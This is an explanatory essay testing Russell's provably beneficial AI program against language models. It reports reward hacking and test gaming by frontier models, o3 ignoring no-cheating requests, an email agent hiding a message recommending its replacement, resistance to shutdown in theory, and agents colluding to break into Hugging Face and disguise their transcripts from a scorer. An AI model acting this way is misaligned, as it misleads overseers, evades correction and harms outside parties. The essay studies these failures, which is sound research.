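# The provably beneficial AI program's predictions, tested against language models

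## The program and the systems it is judged against

Provably beneficial AI is a research agenda that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has pursued with colleagues since about 2016. Its premise is that people build machines to pursue fixed goals but are bad at writing down everything they care about, so a capable enough machine will reach its goal at the expense of whatever they left out. Russell and his colleagues propose building machines that are unsure what people want, learn it from them, and defer to them when they object. Most of the program's founding texts predate ChatGPT and were written mostly with robots and planning software in mind. Language models, which are networks that produce text, have since become the main form of AI.

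Russell wrote, with Peter Norvig, an AI textbook used at more than 1,300 universities. By 2013, he recounts in *Human Compatible*, he thought the danger from superhuman AI was possibly the most important question facing humanity. Before that book came out, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, June 2016) recast the problem mathematically as a game between a person and a robot. That August, Berkeley launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) under Russell, with $5,555,550 over five years from the Open Philanthropy Project (CHAI, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI*, 2016). In a statement that ran in Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots That Can Learn*, Russell said that having designers specify a robot's values "would probably be a disaster" and that robots should watch people and learn from them.

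A second paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), examined when a robot would let a person turn it off. It came out in November 2016 and appeared at a conference in 2017. Around the same time, Russell named the program in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. His book for general readers, *Human Compatible*, came out in October 2019, and he restated the case in an essay, *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), in the spring of 2022. ChatGPT appeared that November and, according to CHAI's *Progress Report*, set off a race among technology firms, start-ups and researchers to build ever more capable language models. Penguin reissued *Human Compatible* in Britain in September 2023 with an afterword on developments since 2019 (CHAI, *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023*, 2023).

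### The standard model

Russell criticises a way of building machines that he calls the standard model. People choose a fixed objective, and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. A route planner looks for the shortest path to a destination. A reinforcement learner, which improves by trial and error, looks for the behaviour that earns the largest total reward. Russell points out that this approach is much older than AI and extends well beyond it. Control theorists minimise cost functions, statisticians minimise expected losses, and economists maximise welfare. The approach also works very well in domains like chess and Go, where the rules define winning.

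The program's usual example of a badly specified objective is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold. His wish was granted exactly, so his food turned to gold too. The wish was at fault because it left out the things Midas cared about but had not thought to mention. Russell also gives the example of a household robot that cooks the family cat for dinner because it does not take into account that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value.

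The worry goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who watched a checkers program learn to outplay its author. In 1960 Wiener warned that anyone using a machine they cannot easily interrupt should make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

This problem gets worse as machines improve. A weak optimiser with a slightly wrong objective mostly does a mediocre job, but a strong one finds ways of meeting the objective that nobody considered when they wrote it, and those are the ways most likely to harm something the objective omits. Russell adds that a capable machine with a fixed objective has reason to act in advance so that nobody can prevent it from succeeding. He therefore thinks the mistake is in the definition of AI itself. It makes sense for people to pursue their own objectives, but much less sense for them to deploy machines whose objectives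 may differ from theirs.

### Three principles

Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a short paper that takes its title from the book's subtitle, restates the three principles of *Human Compatible*. In slightly different words, they are:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the outset, the machine does not know for certain what those preferences are.
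3. Whatever the machine learns about them comes, ultimately, from what people do.

These are instructions to designers, and Russell does not suggest typing them into a machine. In them, "preferences" covers everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, and "behaviour" includes choices, commands, requests, permissions and inaction. In the earlier essay, Russell wrote of human "values" where the book has "preferences", and he added that the machine may never be completely certain about them.

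The first principle is, in a sense, a fixed objective, because the machine always tries to maximise the human's reward. But the machine does not know what that reward is. If someone could specify human objectives completely and correctly, the second principle would be unnecessary and the approach would reduce to the standard model.

### The assistance game

The 2016 paper turned this into mathematics. Its authors called their construction a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, or CIRL; Russell later preferred "assistance game". There are two players, a human H and a robot R. A parameter θ (theta) stands for what the human wants. For any given θ, a reward function assigns a number to each combination of a state of the world, a human action and a robot action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the game run as follows:

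1. Chance sets the starting state and θ. H sees θ. R does not, and has only a prior P(θ), meaning a probability for each value that θ might take.
2. Both players look at the current state and each chooses an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the true θ, and each sees what the other did. R cannot read θ off the reward, because its strategy may depend only on the states and actions it has observed.
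4. R revises its probabilities for θ in the light of what H did, the world moves to a new state, and the players choose again. Later rewards may count for less than earlier ones.

Step 4 uses Bayes' rule, which makes the new probability of θ proportional to P(θ) times the probability that a person with that θ would have done what H just did. For example, suppose a kitchen robot starts with even odds on whether its owner wants coffee or tea, and the owner takes down the teapot. If people who want tea do that eight mornings in ten, and people who want coffee do it one morning in ten, the odds move to eight to one and the probability of tea rises to about 0.89. This changes the robot's belief about its owner's preferences but not its goal, which is still to satisfy them.

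Saying that H "knows" θ is a little misleading. Russell means that people act as if they knew it, much as they can tell "cat" from "cut" without being able to state the acoustic rule.

The game grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique in which a machine watches someone and infers the reward function that would explain their behaviour. It assumes that the person acts as well as possible, and as though nobody were learning from them. But an owner who simply makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot less well than one who explains the steps, shows it where the spare coffee is, and lets it ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Because both players in the game receive the same reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone adding teaching or learning as a separate goal.

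The paper's own example makes the gain easy to calculate. A person makes two office items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Let θ be 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. Working alone, this person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. Suppose the robot started by treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and interprets the person's choice as expert behaviour. It learns only that θ is above one half, so it takes the average of the remaining values, 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person had made one of each, giving up 0.04 in value, the robot would have inferred a near-even preference and made 50 of each, worth 50. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement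 Learning*, later solved larger games and found the same kind of teaching, with the robot interpreting the human's actions as lessons.

The office example has a learning phase, then a deployment phase in which the robot works alone. Once the robot can get no more evidence, its best policy is to maximise its average estimate of the reward, and its remaining uncertainty does not affect what it does. Uncertainty changes behaviour only while the machine can still learn more, which is why Russell describes the main difference between his model and the standard one as a flow of information about preferences at "run-time", while the machine is serving people.

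### How a language model is made

Developers build a language model in stages, and the quantity they optimise changes along the way.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer shows a large neural network passages from an enormous collection of writing and has it assign a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a fragment of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the whole collection. The loss on a single word is about 0.7 if the network gave the right word a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Russell described GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, as a very large network trained to predict the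 next word. The loss doesn't measure what the text does to a reader or whether anyone wants it. The trained network continues documents, so it may well follow a question with four more questions, as an exam paper would.

The developer then fine-tunes the model on example dialogues, written or selected by people, in which an assistant answers helpfully. Training works much as before, except that the loss is typically computed only on the assistant's words. The model is still learning to imitate, but the developer has narrowed down whom it imitates.

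Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds a reward to training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 survey, describes the basic loop as it stood before chatbots. A system produces behaviour and improves it by ordinary reinforcement learning, people compare pairs of short segments of that behaviour, and a further training step fits a reward function to their choices. In a language model, the segments are usually rival answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns from the comparisons to score any answer with a single number. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. Training therefore maximises one network's estimate of human approval, which may not match the approval itself.

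In reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, developers choose problems that a program can grade. The model writes an attempt, often reasoning at length before it answers. The program runs the code against a test suite or compares the final number with an answer key, and training makes the attempts that passed more likely. The objective is the pass rate, so how the model reached its answer matters only if the program checks that too. Mathematics and programming suit the method best because their answers are easy to check.

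Deploying a model as an agent usually does not change its weights. Ordinary software runs the model in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or an edit to a file, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input text. The model then writes the next command. It acts on an instruction in plain language, using habits learned in earlier stages of training. Developers also train models on tool-using tasks before deployment, and they may use records of deployment to train a successor. The user's current wishes normally reach the model as added text, which sometimes includes notes saved from earlier sessions.

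### Planners and imitators

The program's papers describe a machine that plans. It has a reward function, or a probability distribution over reward functions, and chooses actions by working out their consequences. This design matched the way AI was done when Russell entered the field. CHAI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023) reports that he told the US Senate that, for most of the field's history, researchers broke intelligence into components, worked out the mathematics of each and assembled the parts. Deep learning, he said, had changed that, first in vision and speech and then in language. As late as 2022 he thought the field would probably return to the earlier approach.

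A pretrained network has no explicit prior over θ in its code, and no designer has given it a list of human goals. It learned about human preferences from human writing, along with everything else it learned there. Russell expected the vast written and filmed record of human life to help machines build models of human values. But he was describing evidence for a machine to study, whereas a language model is first trained to produce more text like it.

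The later stages of training reintroduce fixed objectives. RLHF and reinforcement learning on checkable rewards both fit Russell's description of the standard model quite closely, since developers supply a score and training pushes the model to raise it. Present-day systems are therefore trained first to imitate text and then to raise a score, and it can be hard to tell which part of training produced a given behaviour. A model that accepts correction may be copying the cooperative people in its training text or may have learned that raters prefer compliance. Neither would be the mechanism of the assistance game, in which a robot accepts correction because the correction is evidence about θ.

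## What the program predicted, and how each prediction can be scored

Russell and his colleagues made three kinds of claim: forecasts that something will happen, conditionals about how a machine would behave if someone built it in a particular way, and recommendations about how people should build machines. Scoring the program fairly requires distinguishing them, but readers easily confuse them because Russell often puts all three in the future tense, sometimes on the same page.

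### Forecasts, conditionals and recommendations

The clearest forecast is in the 2022 essay, where Russell wrote that the standard model would become "progressively untenable" in real-world applications because people find it so hard to state their objectives completely and correctly. Events could prove this wrong whatever anyone thinks of the program's remedy. He set no date for it. (His forecast that the field would return to its earlier approach did have a date: "in the coming decade", or by about 2032.)

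Conditional predictions are more common. In slides for a talk, Russell (2019) wrote that a robot with a given objective has an incentive to disable its own off-switch, since it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, and that a robot uncertain about its objective won't behave this way. In *Human Compatible*, later that year, Russell put it more strongly: uncertain machines "will necessarily defer to humans", meaning they will ask permission, accept correction and let people switch them off. This prediction applies only to machines that are uncertain about their objectives, which he goes on to say researchers could build only by replacing part of the foundations of their field. If nobody builds such a machine, the prediction is untested rather than false.

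The program also made recommendations. Russell (2017), in slides for a conference that January, urged researchers to reorient "the general thrust of AI research" towards provably beneficial systems. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives a reason: people cannot always articulate their values and needs, so they must design technologies that respond to them "by their very constitution". The three principles are recommendations too. A recommendation that developers ignored is not a false forecast. The advice could still be bad, but to show that, a critic has to argue about what would have happened if developers had followed it, which means assessing conditionals again.

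Russell calls the standard model a "dead end" because people "might succeed too well" at building systems with fixed objectives, not because he expects those systems to stop improving. A run of powerful systems trained on fixed objectives is therefore no evidence against this claim, although it does bear on whether the standard model is becoming "untenable".

### What the conditionals assume

Some of the conditionals are theorems, which no event can refute, but real machines may not satisfy their assumptions. Russell warns in *Human Compatible* that a proof from false axioms is a proof about an imaginary world. He compares the theorist to an engineer who assumes that a steel beam is perfectly rigid. Real beams bend, but the engineer can rely on the result if the calculated forces would bend the beam only slightly.

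The off-switch theorem needs careful wording. On his 2019 slides, Russell said the robot has a "positive incentive" to let a person switch it off. By 2022 he was calling it "nonnegative", which allows it to be zero. Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at CHAI, explained the conditions in a 2019 newsletter on the book and its background papers. If the person always decides correctly, waiting for the decision is never worse for the robot than acting at once. But a robot that is already sure its action is good gains nothing by waiting, and if the person sometimes makes mistakes, a fairly confident robot may do better by acting at once. Shah also describes a result by Ryan Carey, who showed that a robot that is wrong about the person's reward function may disobey a shutdown instruction.

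So the machine's uncertainty is enough only if it concerns the question at hand, the person can judge that question reasonably well, and the machine hasn't already ruled out the true answer.

The prediction about asking questions has a similar qualification. *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) listed an incentive to "ask questions first" among the properties of optimal solutions to the assistance game. A machine that plays the game badly might never ask anything, even when it is very uncertain.

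### Outcome and mechanism

Each prediction can be scored on whether the outcome occurred and whether it occurred by the mechanism Russell gave. For example, if companies abandoned fixed objectives because a regulator banned them, the standard model would have become untenable, but the difficulty of writing objectives would have contributed little.

The first step in scoring a conditional prediction is to check whether anyone has built the machine it describes. For the program's predictions about uncertain machines, that machine must have explicit objective uncertainty, meaning that it stores and updates probabilities for possible human objectives and uses them to choose actions, as the robot in the assistance game does. The prediction that uncertain machines ask questions does not imply that a machine that asks is uncertain in Russell's sense. A chatbot therefore does not meet the condition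 just because it writes "I'm not sure what you want". It may ask a question because human raters preferred answers with questions in them.

The mechanism that makes a system ask questions affects where it will keep asking them. An ideal robot in an assistance game asks when the answer is worth the interruption, and stops when it has learned enough. A model that has picked up a habit of asking will probably ask in situations that resemble its training, whether or not much depends on the answer. The two might behave identically in ordinary use, but could behave differently in an unfamiliar situation where a wrong guess would do serious harm.

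The word "incentive" is also a problem. A robot may have an incentive to disable its off-switch, in the sense that doing so would raise its score, without being able to work this out. Its failure to resist would then not be evidence for or against Russell's argument. But if a defender could explain away every failure this way, the prediction could never be shown false, so its condition should require a machine that can foresee the shutdown and has some means of preventing it.

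### The statements to score

| Statement | Source and date | Kind | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines will meet fixed objectives in ways that people do not want | Russell, 2019 | Forecast | Systems score well by routes their designers did not intend, because the objective left something out | Developers write objectives that hold up under strong optimisation |
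| The standard model will become "progressively untenable" | Russell, 2022 | Forecast | Misstated objectives cause more trouble as real-world use grows, and developers look for a replacement | Developers keep using fixed objectives at a steady or falling cost |
| Systems that optimise engagement will change their users | Russell, 2019 | Claim about existing systems, extended into a forecast | Users' preferences shift, and the system learned to shift them because this raised its score | Preferences stay as they were, or shift for other reasons |
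| Economic pressure will favour machines that learn preferences | *Human Compatible*, 2019, in Shah's summary | Forecast | Buyers pay for systems that learn what they want, and developers compete to supply them | Buyers prefer capable systems that learn little about them |
| An uncertain machine will ask | Russell, 2017 | Conditional | A machine with explicit objective uncertainty asks when the answer could change its action | Such a machine guesses when asking would have been cheap and useful |
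| An uncertain machine will let people switch it off | Russell, 2019 | Conditional | Such a machine leaves the switch alone because a person's decision to use it is informative | Such a machine evades the switch although the theorem's assumptions hold |
| A machine with a fixed objective has an incentive to disable its off-switch | Russell, 2019 | Conditional | A system that can plan interferes with shutdown in order to finish its task | Such systems accept shutdown even when they could prevent it and it costs them the task |
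| General-purpose AI needs conceptual breakthroughs beyond more data and computing power | Russell, 2022 | Forecast | Larger versions of existing methods stall until someone finds a new idea | Larger versions of existing methods get there |

The first statement is milder than Russell's best-known version, which is that if people put the wrong objective into a machine more intelligent than they are, the machine will achieve it "and we lose". It is hard to check when a machine meets that condition. Russell himself doubts that AI will exceed human intelligence at any single moment, because abilities vary so much between kinds of task. His example is a search engine, which remembers very well but cannot plan at all. The milder version's condition is easier to check, because developers optimise machines for fixed objectives all the time.

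In *Human Compatible*, Russell presents the claim about engagement as a description of what social media had already done, not as a forecast. The algorithms that select content are typically designed to maximise the probability that a user clicks. He writes that making people's preferences more predictable achieves this better than showing them what they like, since a predictable user is easier to supply with things to click on. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so moving users towards the extremes can increase clicks. He then asks the reader to imagine what "a really intelligent algorithm" could do, which can be tested against later systems. The mechanism will be much harder to establish than the outcome, because someone's politics may also harden when an algorithm keeps supplying what they already like, or because of events offline.

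The economic forecast is separate from the 2022 essay's remark about safety standards. According to Shah, *Human Compatible* is optimistic that researchers will leave the standard model, because it is poor at learning preferences and there is huge economic pressure to learn them. Shah says he would pay a lot for an assistant that learned when he likes to hold meetings and scheduled them by itself. In the essay, Russell thought incentives would favour strict safety standards early on, since one company's failure could damage a whole industry. A boom in personal assistants would support the forecast about preferences but would not test the remark about standards. It also would not be enough for the program if companies made their money by learning during training what people in general like, because Russell's model depends on learning preferences at run time from the person the machine is serving.

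"Untenable" and "conceptual breakthrough" are both open to interpretation. If developers patched a fixed objective every month for ten years, observers could disagree about whether that was untenable or just maintenance. Russell's defenders and critics could likewise disagree about whether any successful new training method was a breakthrough or more of the same. A rough but usable test for a breakthrough is whether the method already existed, at least in outline, when Russell wrote.

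### Why a score needs rivals

An outcome that everyone expected is weak evidence for any one view over another. Bayes' rule, which the robot uses in the assistance game, shows how weak. Suppose the program gives a 95 per cent chance that machines will exploit gaps in their objectives, and a rival view gives 90 per cent. When machines do so, the odds in favour of the program over the rival rise by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or only about 1.06. If the rival had given 30 per cent, the factor would be about 3.2. These figures are invented because nobody wrote down numbers in 2019, but some of the disagreements were clear even without them.

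Shah's is the most useful, because he agreed with so much of the book. He thought Russell was right to replace the standard model with machines that pursue people's objectives. But he could imagine learning alone producing powerful AI, without the conceptual breakthroughs Russell thought necessary, and he suspected that OpenAI and DeepMind were already operating on that assumption. He also thought the danger would depend on how powerful AI was built. If it comes from a learning process, developers face what researchers call the inner alignment problem, in which training may produce a system that pursues some goal other than the one it was trained on. He therefore expected that optimising the right objective would not be enough, even if the system had only one person to serve.

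The mechanism test distinguishes between two explanations for a trained system's misbehavior. The developers may have rewarded the wrong thing, as Russell's account would suggest, or they may have rewarded the right thing and got a system that learned something else, which is closer to Shah's worry. Telling these apart requires looking at what the training rewarded as well as what the system did.

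Other critics doubted that a highly intelligent machine would make Midas-type errors at all. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, discussed Russell's example of a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by eliminating people. She objected that such a machine would have to be far smarter than any human and still lack common sense. She argued that a machine's objectives would develop along with its other abilities, through being embedded in human society and culture, so nobody could simply insert them. Common sense, values and social judgment would temper how the machine pursued its objectives, because general intelligence "cannot exist" without these qualities. She admitted that she could not prove this. David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, made a similar complaint in his October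 2019 review of Russell's book in *Nature*. He struggled to see any intelligence in Russell's imagined robot, which asphyxiates humanity in the process of removing the acid from the oceans.

Evidence can address Mitchell and Leslie's disagreement with Russell about the first statement in the table. If they are right, Midas-type errors should become rarer as machines become more generally capable, without anyone having to redesign the objective. If Russell is right, better machines should exploit a bad objective more thoroughly. Mitchell also thought that generally intelligent AI was many decades away, if not centuries, but that is a separate forecast and could be wrong even if her argument about common sense is right. She could defend that argument by saying that any machine that made a Midas-type error was not generally intelligent, so the test is fair only if people define general ability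 before they look at the errors.

A machine with common sense could explain, when asked, that nobody wants the climate fixed by killing everyone, even if its training still rewarded it for lowering the carbon dioxide reading. Mitchell's view requires common sense to govern what the machine does as well.

### The older worry

More than half a century before the program, Wiener (1960) warned about the purposes people put into machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined commanders training a machine on war games to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. If the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, he wrote, the machine might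 win on points even if the country did not survive. He thought such results were likely whenever a person working with a machine towards a common purpose had communicated that purpose incompletely.

If machines do exploit badly stated objectives, Wiener deserves much of the credit for predicting it, and the program deserves only part. He left it to people to get the purpose right and to keep their understanding of machines up to date with the machines' performance. Russell and his colleagues added the idea of a machine that is itself unsure of the purpose. Evidence about whether machines ask questions, defer to people and learn preferences at run time bears on this addition much more directly than another example of a badly chosen objective does.

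Wiener also had a different explanation of why people might fail to stop a machine. Russell's robot with a fixed objective has a reason to interfere with its off switch. Wiener worried that a machine may work through its data so fast that its operators don't know until too late that they ought to turn it off, even though the switch works and the machine does nothing to interfere with it. When people fail to stop a harmful system in time, an investigator would therefore have to find out whether the system resisted or whether nobody noticed what it was doing.

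## Specification gaming

The program's mildest prediction is that machines will meet fixed objectives in ways that people do not want. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines it as an action that a model's developers or users did not intend but that scores highly on the model's evaluation function.

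An honest mistake, like specification gaming, is unintended, but it earns no reward. GPT-5-mini made such a mistake in a grid puzzle in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), where it steered towards lava because it had misjudged where the safe gap was. Misuse is also different from gaming, because the system does what its user intended and the harm comes from that intention.

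Before 2020, an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race, and a simulated claw fooled a human observer by hovering in front of the ball it should have grabbed. Both examples appear in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which takes them from a collection that DeepMind researchers published in 2020.

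The boat agent could not have known it was doing anything wrong. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, points out in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people expected it to play. Many language models can describe quite accurately what the user wanted, but they game the task anyway. Both behaviours fit the definition of specification gaming, but they probably need different explanations.

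### How often models do it

Nishimura-Gasparian and his co-authors built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something it shouldn't:

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | The model gives friendly customers a link for rating it more often than it gives one to angry customers |
| Data entry | The model makes up a summary of an article whose file is empty |
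| Email assistant | The model hides an email that recommends replacing it more often than a similar email about a different tool |
| Sales | The model reaches its quota by logging an invalid sale |
| Coding, easy problems | The model submits code that passes every test, although one of the tests is wrong |
| Coding, hard problems | The same, with harder problems |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | The model picks a wrong answer that the question says will score well |
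| Multiple choice, rewarded action | The model picks a misaligned action, meaning one at odds with what people want, because it carries a high reward |

All the frontier models tested, mostly from 2025, gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of these settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. The six models with adjustable reasoning length all gamed more at the high setting than at the low one, although for three of them the difference was small enough to be noise.

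To see whether reinforcement learning was responsible, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the developer had made the second model from the first by adding reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, including mathematics and code with checkable answers. The second model gamed more in every pair, by between 32 and 170 per cent in relative terms. The smallest increase came from a pair whose first model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of other reasoning models, and the next smallest was 56 per cent. On average, the rate of gaming rose by 43 per cent in the non-coding settings and by 301 per cent, or about fourfold, in the coding ones, possibly because much of the reinforcement learning had used coding problems.

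*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a larger gap. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data or searching through logs, all of which they could do honestly. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining, but DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 mostly on examples and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 took an illegitimate shortcut in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. Reinforcement learning may not account for all of the gap, because all of the two models' training after pretraining differed. Among OpenAI's models, the rate ranged from 0.9 per cent for GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, to 11.8 per cent for o3, a reasoning model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts.

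Thaman also wrote versions of the tasks that offered the same shortcuts but required about twice as many steps to complete without them. All 13 models took shortcuts more often on these versions, with rates rising to 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 19.6 per cent for o3. The increase for each of the two Claude models is too small to mean much on its own, but it would be surprising if all 13 rates rose by chance.

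Newer models also game specifications. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, where a model has to find a hidden string in a simulated computer system while staying within set limits. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reports that every model it checked attempted to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 per cent. The rate was 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. With samples of that size, the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be chance, but the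 gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't.

Models commonly cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the test software for the answer. AISI had accidentally made one task impossible to solve. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

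When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If METR counted cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11.3 hours. If it counted cheating as success, the estimate was over 270 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but with a margin of error running from 13 hours to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

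Most of this evidence comes from tests, but Rogero also cites a study of real coding sessions. The research group Transluce looked for models that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and found severe cases in nearly 2 per cent of transcripts.

### What limits the figures

An average of these percentages would not be meaningful because the researchers counted different things. AISI counted attempts, including failed ones. In most of Nishimura-Gasparian's settings, an attempt counted only if the model reached the high score. Thaman counted any run in which a model opened certain grader files. METR's 2025 figures include runs in which o3 looked for an answer key that did not exist.

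Several of the tests also push models unusually hard toward gaming the specification. In the sales setting, the instructions make the quota the model's "top priority" and tell it only to "avoid" large discounts, and the legitimate sales are not enough to reach the quota. A model that logs a heavily discounted sale has arguably followed its instructions, although logging a colleague's sale as its own is harder to defend. In the coding settings, the instructions require a program that both matches the description and passes all the tests, which is impossible when one of the tests is wrong. These settings are useful for comparing models, but they provide little evidence of how often an ordinary user will encounter the problem.

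Low scores can also look like gaming. Çağatan and Zhao converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, to text so that language models could play them. Each puzzle has an observed reward, which the model sees, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. In one puzzle, all four models took a shortcut through a hazardous area whether or not a supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini earned 28.09 on the observed reward there but only 13.39 on the hidden one.

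Their version of the boat race is less clear. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward, much like the old boat agent, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. But GPT-5-mini earned only 9.43 out of a possible 50 or so on the observed reward, less than the 24.07 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned by racing properly. By Nishimura-Gasparian's definition, GPT-5-mini barely gamed the task, because its behaviour did not score well.

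The puzzle prompts also left out the objective. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, so part of its failure came from not being told what to do. They then trained smaller models on the observed reward, which reliably raised that reward without improving the hidden one, because the models settled on the first rewarding strategy they found and stopped searching for a safer one. This result is closer to Russell's prediction than the results from models without this training.

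Researchers also disagree about whether more capable models game more. Rogero lists a report by Cursor, a maker of coding software, which found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark, found the same, except for Claude models, while SpecBench, another benchmark, found the opposite. AISI found no clear trend and suspects that the details of training matter more than capability. Thaman's results are consistent with this. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed similar shares of his tasks (88.5 and 87.9 per cent), but o3 took shortcuts in 11.8 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. Rogero is more confident that capable models game in more sophisticated ways, which would also make the gaming harder to detect. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the model it used to search for cheating may have missed some.

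### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a specific flaw. The agents should have been isolated from each other. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into its servers.

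Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that in 30 to 40 per cent of its programs, the intended flaw does not let anyone break in. The agents therefore looked for a general way to fool the scorer, the program that graded them. The investigators concluded that the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained an answer by the wrong route. OpenAI had never switched that check on, but the agents put a lot of effort into making their transcripts look legitimate.

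The instructions were explicit that only the intended flaw counted. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their "peers". *Brief independent investigation* also describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and did not join.

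The investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, because there were over a thousand and they were very long. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and the rest ran on an unreleased one. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so their account of the agents' motives is less certain than their account of what the agents did.

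### Models that know what the user wanted

In the program's usual picture, a machine pursues its objective literally, as in the Midas story. OpenAI's o3 behaved differently in a test where METR asked it to write fast code for a calculation. It took the finished answer from the grading software instead. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

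On another task, METR also tried telling o3 not to game the test. With the original prompt, o3 proposed to game it in 80 per cent of 20 runs. The rate was 95 per cent when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, 80 per cent with a request not to cheat, and 70 per cent with a request not to reward hack. It was also 70 per cent when the prompt said that the work would help scientists fight Alzheimer's disease and asked for no shortcuts. With only 20 runs per prompt, a difference of two or three runs means little, but the requests clearly did not solve the problem, although a machine that took its instructions literally would have obeyed them.

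One explanation is that training rewarded gaming. Suppose a model attempts an easy coding problem 100 times, solves it honestly 40 times and games the tests twice. If the grader checks only whether the tests pass, training reinforces all 42 attempts, nearly all of them honest. On a problem the model can't solve, the only attempts that pass may be the two that gamed the tests, so training reinforces only gaming. METR favours an explanation like this. It notes that a model isn't rewarded for its score in an evaluation, so the gaming that evaluators see is probably behaviour the model learned in training and carried over to a similar situation.

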